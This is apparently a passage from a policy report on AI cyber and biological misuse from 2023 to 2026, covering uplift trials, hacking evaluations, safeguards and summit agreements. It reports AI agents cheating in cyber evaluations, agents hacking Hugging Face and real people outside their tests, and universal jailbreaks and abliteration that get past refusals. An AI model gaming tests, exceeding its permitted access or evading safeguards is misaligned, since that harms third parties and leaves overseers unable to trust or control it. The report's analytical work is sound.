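| Physical supply chains still hold back sophisticated physical attacks to 2025 | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | Not contradicted, but the largest laboratory trial supplied the materials and so did not test it |
| Better models add to dual-use capability in biology | None ("potential to increase") | Large gains in planning and analysis, but no significant gain in finished laboratory work in 2025 |
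| Models give hackers more help as they improve | None ("expected to increase") | Models' own hacking skill rose steeply |
| Defence lags behind attack in the short term | None ("may") | Mixed: AI now finds flaws very quickly, but the share that attackers exploit has not risen |

### Scoring the two dated forecasts

The forecasts about automated hacking and open models are the easiest to score, because each has a probability and a deadline. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The UK government scores 0.09 on hacking and about 0.02 on open models, using the middle of each probability range. These are good scores, but two forecasts are far too few to show that its probabilities were reliable.

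The score for hacking also doesn't show how close the forecast came to being wrong. At the end of 2025, AI models were still failing most stages of a realistic simulated attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed one from start to finish. An official who had put the chance at 1% in 2023 would have a better Brier score than the government, even though that estimate would have been worse advice for ministers.

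The forecast about open models was correct, but they were only months behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models at hacking by 6 to 10 months, and that the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. The strongest open model tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and matched closed models from February on short tasks. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models in the comparison.

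AISI's figures suggest how long a government has to prepare for each new generation of open models, which worried Viscount Camrose in 2023. Defenders have a few months when only closed models have a given level of hacking skill. After that, anyone may be able to download a model with the same skill and no safeguards. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026.

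### Biology: from written plans to the laboratory

The first controlled studies of biological uplift appeared in January 2024. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts judged the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test in which 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, answered research questions. Participants with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Both studies tested written answers, and the models they used are long out of date.

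Anthropic ran its own trials with beginners in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that these trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The results were one reason Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under the level 3 protections it had first described before Bletchley. Trials of this kind had involved only about 8 to 10 participants each.

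In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with those who used the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

A 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success can mean a much smaller increase in the number of people who succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone, which is one success for every four failures. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 54 successes in 100, or 2.7 times as many. AISI's published summary gives neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so readers cannot work out how much the success rate rose.

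*LLM Novice Uplift*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, covers a wider range of computer-based work. Ten people without a science background answered written biology questions, some with language models and some without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each. Across eight sets of tasks, beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also attempted four of the sets, and beginners with models outscored them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

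The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. The beginners were therefore not getting the best out of the models, and the uplift might grow as people learn to use them better, even if the models stay the same. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. The small number of participants also makes the figure of 4.16 uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

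None of this involved hands-on laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States made a first attempt to measure practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried a standard procedure with bacteria. Some could use an AI reasoning model, while the control group had only the internet. The researchers started from Sandbrink's 2023 point that an untrained person usually lacks skill more than knowledge.

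*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but only safety training, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

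Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for the trial to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. This rules out a very large benefit from 2025 models, but not a moderate one.

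Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with language models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate included no benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with language models became less convinced that the models were helping.

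Hong and colleagues concluded that computer-based tests can overstate what people achieve in a laboratory. AISI had been more positive in its *Trends Report*, writing that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Motivation may explain that link, because keen people may both use a model more and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between model use and success in the cell-growing task.

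*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) complicates the obvious explanation for the gap between planning and practice, which is tacit knowledge. The paper reanalyzes the trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on one task in which people first chose materials and a method at a computer and then did the work by hand. Of the 77 people with language models, 60 requested materials, and the original trial recorded 56 of those as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt.

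Twelve people succeeded at that task, so the success rate for the manual part is 21% if measured against 56 and 41% if measured against 29. Much of what had looked like clumsiness therefore came from the models' bad advice about choices that a better model might get right. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, and that future trials could find greater uplift.

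The reanalysis also has limits. People who chose the right materials may also have been better with their hands, so 41% is probably too high for those who chose the wrong ones. Nobody did new laboratory work with the 2026 models, so the greater uplift is still a prediction.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) went further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest form of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience protects the public less than many experts assume. They based this on roughly 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their colleagues, not on a trial. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that published the article, also had staff working on the reanalysis and on *LLM Novice Uplift*, so the three warnings are not independent.

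Most of the trials recruited novices, which fits the fear that AI would enable more people to do harm. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, points out that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. A trial limited to novices could therefore find no uplift even if AI helps people with some training.

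Companies' own tests still vary in quality. Before releasing Beam, the developer Reflection ran a small trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial had no laboratory work and no statistically significant result, but concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The design cannot support that conclusion, because participants relied only on their assigned model and no group used the internet alone. Beginners could perform equally well with two useless models or two very helpful ones. The comparison could at most show whether Beam added to the danger Kimi K3 already posed.

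### Hacking: what AISI measured

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it can compare models over time. Its first results, published in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards. The models could solve simple hacking challenges written for secondary-school pupils but struggled with those written for university students.

AISI's *Trends Report* the following year described much faster progress than the early results suggested. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of "apprentice" tasks, which require up to about three years' professional experience. By late 2025, the best models completed half of them. That year AISI also tested the first model to complete a task that would normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience.

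AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. A model with a one-hour "time horizon" at 50% reliability succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. On AISI's hacking tasks, this horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Lyptus Research, a separate firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, reached a similar figure, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on general software work.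 The table converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, AISI's November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking tasks since late 2024, AISI's February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Hacking tasks since 2024, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| General software tasks since late 2024, from METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

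Over two years, doubling every 4.7 months instead of every eight produces growth of about 34 times instead of 8. Neither rate is certain to hold. AISI fitted its trend to a small number of models, and for almost two-thirds of its tasks it used experts' estimates of how long a human would take, not measured times. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then broke the trend, succeeding at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks even though the institute had limited how much text they could process. The tests had become too easy to measure how far ahead these models were. In July 2026, AISI said it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes some scores harder to interpret.

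AISI's simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", are better evidence about automation than isolated tasks, because a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, and neither has defenders who notice and respond, so success does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended network.

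AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows their capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get from them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called it "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to expose less to the internet.

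Within a year of the 2023 forecast's deadline, AI could break through a simulated network without human help, which is one reading of "fully automate." These tests don't show whether AI can do everything a criminal group does against alert defenders, which is a broader reading.

### How well safeguards held

The discussion paper's claim that users could easily get past safeguards was accurate and in one sense still is. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models despite the safeguards.

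For some systems, however, safeguards have become much harder for experts to break. AISI tested the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards, using a known weakness, and more than seven hours to break the second's, which required a new method. Most attackers are less skilled than AISI's testers, so safeguards like the second model's may stop many of them. But they work only until somebody shares the method or automates the work. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems.

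Safeguards also differed between cyber and biological misuse. Companies had put more effort into blocking biological misuse than most other kinds, and AISI found it much easier to get other harmful requests past the safeguards. One reason may be that questions about security flaws are often dual-use, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for a biological weapon.

AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mainly on how much work the company had put into them. The safeguards on two open models barely hindered AISI's hacking tests.

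### What happened outside the tests

Anthropic reported the best-known case of deliberate misuse in November 2025. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented what it had found, so the attackers had to check its results. The hacking was close to fully automated, and it happened before the deadline in the 2023 forecast. These details come from Anthropic's own investigation.

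A state-backed group already has skilled staff, so it mainly gains speed from AI. The UK's September 2023 scoping text covered only "non-state actors" and would have left this case out, but the Declaration's wording includes it.

There is much less evidence of biological misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had blocked the conversations although no law required it to. Like the spies, these users were trained, which supports the review's point about who gains most from AI. Concerning research is still a long way from an attack, and dual-use work can look alarming even when its purpose is innocent.

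Other incidents involved no malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

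AISI described a similar incident of its own in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have a real attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work.

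These were loss-of-control incidents in cybersecurity. The Declaration's wording allows for that combination, and the discussion paper treated it mostly as a future possibility. The incidents also showed a risk of the testing that governments and companies had agreed to at Bletchley. To measure hacking skill realistically, testers have to give a model some freedom to hack, and a capable model may then harm people the tests are meant to protect.

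The number of known software flaws is a broader measure of cyber risk. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Although the percentage is steady, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. The 2025 total was less than half as large, so the same percentage gives fewer than 700 for that year. The number of exploited flaws would then have roughly doubled, even though the average flaw was no more likely to be exploited. The count does not show how much damage each attack did or whether AI helped the attackers.

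The surge is also relevant to whether defence would fall behind attack. The UK government had thought that defenders might need much better models before AI could help them find and repair flaws. Models are now good enough to help find flaws, and defenders have told AISI of significant advances in doing so. But someone still has to repair each publicly listed flaw, and attackers can read the list too. In December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre therefore advised organisations to install repairs within hours, according to KBY Technologies.

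## How later summits and institutes treated cyber and biological misuse, 2024–2026

Governments began to rewrite the Bletchley language before most of these test results existed. In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul agreed on a much more specific description of the biological danger but did not mention hacking. By then, the first controlled studies of chatbots and biology had found no statistically significant uplift.

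### From named fields to thresholds: Seoul, May 2024

At the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned neither weapons nor non-state actors, so the Seoul statement gave testers a clearer idea of what to look for.

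The phrase "meaningfully assist" is close to a test of uplift, but ministers did not say what testers should compare the assistance with. A government could therefore still count help that anyone could get from a search engine.

In Seoul, ministers were also more precise about loss of control than the Declaration, which had referred only to "issues of control". They described models that might escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying themselves without permission.

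Ministers omitted hacking without giving a reason, although in 2023 the evidence had been stronger for cyber misuse than for biological misuse. Perhaps international law made chemical and biological weapons easier to write about. The ministers referred to the conventions on those weapons and to Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from non-state groups. They had no comparable treaty on hacking to cite.

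Ministers also planned to set thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK had recommended thresholds to companies in 2023. Governments might agree, for example, that a model needs strong safeguards if it raises beginners' success rate at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task from 5% to 15%. Without such an agreement, governments could disagree about whether that result was a crisis or a modest improvement.

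Brazil, China and Ireland agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Seoul list, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China attended the ministerial session without joining the agreement. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria were not among the countries that agreed at Bletchley to test models. In Seoul they accepted a role in promoting "credible external evaluations", but only for models developed in their own jurisdictions. This was a small gain for Kenya because its people mostly used models built elsewhere.

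The same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), so the core testing group did not grow. Their institutes later formed an international network.

Sixteen companies made separate promises in Seoul. The UK government reported that each would publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure risks such as misuse and when it would consider a risk intolerable. A company that could not keep a risk below that level would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The 16 included Zhipu, a developer from China, a country the Bletchley testing plan had not covered.

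Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, described the framework as setting out the risks that the company itself deemed intolerable. Two companies could therefore find the same biological uplift in their models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its commitment.

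Companies also had a poor record of keeping earlier promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of four leading developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The companies had until the French summit to publish their Seoul thresholds. In December 2025, ten months after that deadline, METR counted only twelve companies with published policies, so by its count at least four of the original 16 Seoul signatories had not published one.

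### Paris and New Delhi: security leaves the summit texts

France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the closing statement, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China and India signed, but the United States and the UK did not.

The Paris statement was very different from Seoul's. According to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, its subjects included human rights, linguistic diversity, gender equality and risks to the integrity of information. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides from a New Zealand university, found nothing concrete in it about AI risks or safety. The statement did not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, or include the shared thresholds that ministers had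 wanted by this date.

Britain and the United States had very different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported Britain's complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, spent most of his speech warning against rules, and told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Some people suspected that Britain simply did not want to break with Washington. That may have played a role, but Britain's stated reason fits what its government did with its institute three days later.

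The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark also criticized the statement. Knott quotes him as saying that it ignored the consensus on smarter-than-human systems "that was agreed at the Bletchley Park Summit". The Declaration's language on control was vaguer than Tegmark suggested, but it did at least include a paragraph on catastrophic harm.

The attention that hacking and biology lost at the Paris summit does not seem to have gone to bias and job losses. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence and security institute, describes risk as "excised" from the programme, with talks on security threats held in hotels around the city. It also found discussion of current harms "notably muted". The prominent announcements were about investment. Critics of Bletchley had argued that catastrophic risks were crowding out everyday ones, but the Paris organisers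 pushed both aside in favour of growth.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, which focused mainly on spreading access to AI and its benefits and covered security only in general terms.

### The renamed institutes

As the summits turned to other subjects, the state testing bodies concentrated more on misuse. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

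The institute had already narrowed its misuse testing to chemistry, biology and hacking a year earlier, so the announcement changed little in that work. The important change was to its work on society, which had originally included bias.

The table sets the four priorities of 2023 beside the research areas that the AI Security Institute now gives as examples of its work.

| Priority in November 2023 | Closest research areas in 2026 |
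|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse |
| Societal impacts, including bias | Human influence; societal resilience |
| System safety and security | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Alignment; control; autonomy |

Critics had feared that misuse would push bias aside. Bias was pushed aside, but misuse only partly replaced it. Three of the seven areas are about whether AI systems do what people intend and whether people can control them, while only cyber misuse and safeguards are directly about malicious users. The list is a poor guide to spending, and although it omits biology, the institute names "dual use science" elsewhere as one of its domains and has kept publishing biological results. Still, describing the institute as a body for biological and cyber misuse would leave out much of its work.

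Some of the institute's societal work also continued in another form. The institute studies how AI might influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, and how society can cope as companies build AI into critical sectors. The research on influence is close to the old concern about disinformation. But neither line of research would show whether a model treats job applicants differently because of their race.

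The institute now works more openly as part of Britain's security system. In October 2026, it and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly published the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which announced protective measures.

The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This list is closer to the Declaration's two fields than the British one is. After President Trump revoked Biden's broader executive order, little remained beyond a narrow list of security risks.

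The list then narrowed further. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises it as an instruction to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced systems. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days.

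The order separated cyber evaluation from biological evaluation. deBlanc-Knowles, in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, pointed out that cyber evaluation had been part of CAISI's mandate, and that giving it a separate process might leave companies unsure which agency to deal with. The separation also has a practical drawback, because a single team can reuse what it learns across the Declaration's two fields. They share many methodological problems, such as how to measure uplift and how to test a model with its safeguards removed.

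### The agreements of autumn 2026

Governments returned to security risks in international texts after AI agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack in the summer of 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament about these cases on 7 September. His statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), described agents taking "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" and included an incident at the government's own institute.

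The first international response was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued on 21 September. The leaders described AI systems hacking without a human hacker, "exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", but did not name deliberate cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Kenya, South Africa and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list.

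The signatories called on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. This wording is stronger than anything from Bletchley or Seoul, but a company cannot make a test legally compulsory for itself, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws that would. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds, but they did not define the thresholds.

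Two days later, experts and company leaders briefed a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, but it has no inspectors. No government would want to oppose a new ban publicly, but the ban would add little without the evaluation and verification systems that Amodei also proposed.

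Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as three major threats at the same meeting. Critics of Bletchley had often raised the concentration of power, and neither renamed institute lists it as a subject.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term his administration now uses for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

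- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, so the accord covers both malicious users and agents that overstep. The White House commitments of July 2023 included bias among their risks, but the accord's list, as Mascellino reports it, does not.

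An outside auditor under the accord judges whether a company's controls are working, not whether its model is too dangerous to release. A company with excellent records and well-run monitoring could pass the audit even if its model gives beginners a great deal of help with a virus. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms in much the same way.

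### The Paris Call

The broadest list of dangerous misuse is in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The participants promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a particular focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] domains". They gave loss of control the same prominence.

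The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories and notes that the text was still open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but not the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. The later version of the text also adds "verification" to the areas in which the participants wanted immediate results.

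Britain turned down a French text in February 2025 because the text did not deal adequately with national security, but this time it signed one that named cyber and biological misuse directly.

The developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control. They would also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the participants agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that people could compare them. This would address a problem with the biology trials, whose results are hard to compare because their designs differ so much. But the most worrying results on biology or hacking are likely to count as sensitive and remain unpublished.

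They also discussed "abliteration", a method of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They recognised the danger but wanted to keep the benefits of open models, which was roughly the position the second roundtable at Bletchley had reached three years earlier.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement was too weak. The agreement sets no shared limits on risk. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

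The table compares the three texts from autumn 2026 with those from Bletchley and Seoul.

| Text | Misuse it names | Who agreed | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cybersecurity and biotechnology, as fields | 28 countries and the EU | Encouraged in general terms |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons | 27 countries and the EU | Outside evaluation, and thresholds to come |
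| Call for Control, September 2026 | None by name | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | "Mandatory" before release |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical | The US president and six companies | Company monitoring, with outside audits |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Nine countries and nine companies by 10 November | Independent, "where appropriate" |

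Fewer countries tended to agree on misuse as the wording became more specific. The United States and China both accepted the vague sentence at Bletchley and the general language of New Delhi. China stayed out of the Seoul statement, which named weapons, and neither country signed the Paris Call. The wording is only part of the explanation, because other things changed in those years, above all the American government. Still, the 28 countries that shared an undefined concern at Bletchley found it much harder to agree once that concern came with evaluators and incident reports.

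### The UN call

At the end of a special summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

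Mia Mottley, prime minister of the host country, Barbados, also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips. Developing countries had made the same request at Bletchley, except that it had not included testing. A country with its own chips and evaluators would not have to wait for Britain or the United States to share test results.

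Guterres gave more detail to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that military uses of AI could amplify risks "in cyberspace, in outer space, and in life sciences", and that these capabilities are within reach of states and armed groups. He still covered the Declaration's two fields, but as part of an argument about war. He gave more attention to autonomous weapons and to AI in the control of nuclear arsenals, and then to false information. Unlike the British in 2023 and the ministers in Seoul, he did not limit the danger to non-state actors.

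allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that the UN Secretary-General's term would end in December, so his successor would have to persuade the governments that had declined to sign more modest texts to accept the idea.

### For and against the narrower framing

The best argument for concentrating on security is still the one Amodei made in 2023, that governments have specialised knowledge of it. Resources are also limited. Britain's AI Security Institute says it now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is a lot for a research team but not enough to study every harm from AI.

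The framing may also have saved the American institute from closure. The Trump administration was hostile to much of what its predecessor had called AI safety, yet it kept the institute and gave it work on weapons and hacking. It might well have closed an institute associated mainly with bias. Both administrations wanted these tests, though they disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy.

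But the division of labour works only if another body covers the harms that the AI Security Institute leaves out. Suppose the online shop uses a model to decide which customers may pay later. The institute could test whether a model can find the flaw in the shop's code, but it would not test whether the shop's model rejects people because of their postcode, a harm that the unions and campaigners had complained about in 2023. Regulators such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission are responsible for that, and the Commission had no AI governance specialists when the House of Lords committee looked into it. The UK government did not equip these regulators any better when it took bias off the institute's agenda.

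A security focus does not guarantee good security testing. The British institute still relies on companies for access to their models, and Anthropic withheld one in September 2026. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Legal powers would help the institute more than narrowing the range of subjects it covers.

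A short list of risks can also reflect current news too closely. Ministers in Seoul left hacking off their list of severe risks, two years before models began to complete simulated attacks on their own. In 2026 the United States focused its new order on hacking, just as Rodriguez and colleagues were finding reasons to expect more biological uplift from newer models. A body with a broad remit can keep testing for one danger while ministers are worried about another.
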